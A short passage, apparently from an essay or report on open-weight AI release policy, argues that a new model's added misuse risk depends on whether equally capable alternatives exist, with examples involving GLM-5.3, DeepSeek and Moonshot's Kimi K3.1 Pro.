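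Substitution also limits how much harm a new release can add. In the example, a fourth unprotected model of the same capability would mostly attract misusers from the other three. However, Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the existing alternatives.

This works only between models of similar capability. Someone who needs help at the level of GLM-5.3 gains little from DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker safeguards. A developer therefore has the most influence over the hazard when its model is clearly ahead of every other open-weight model, because a misuser it blocks cannot download an equally capable model instead. Moonshot did not have such a lead when it removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already scored higher on its test.
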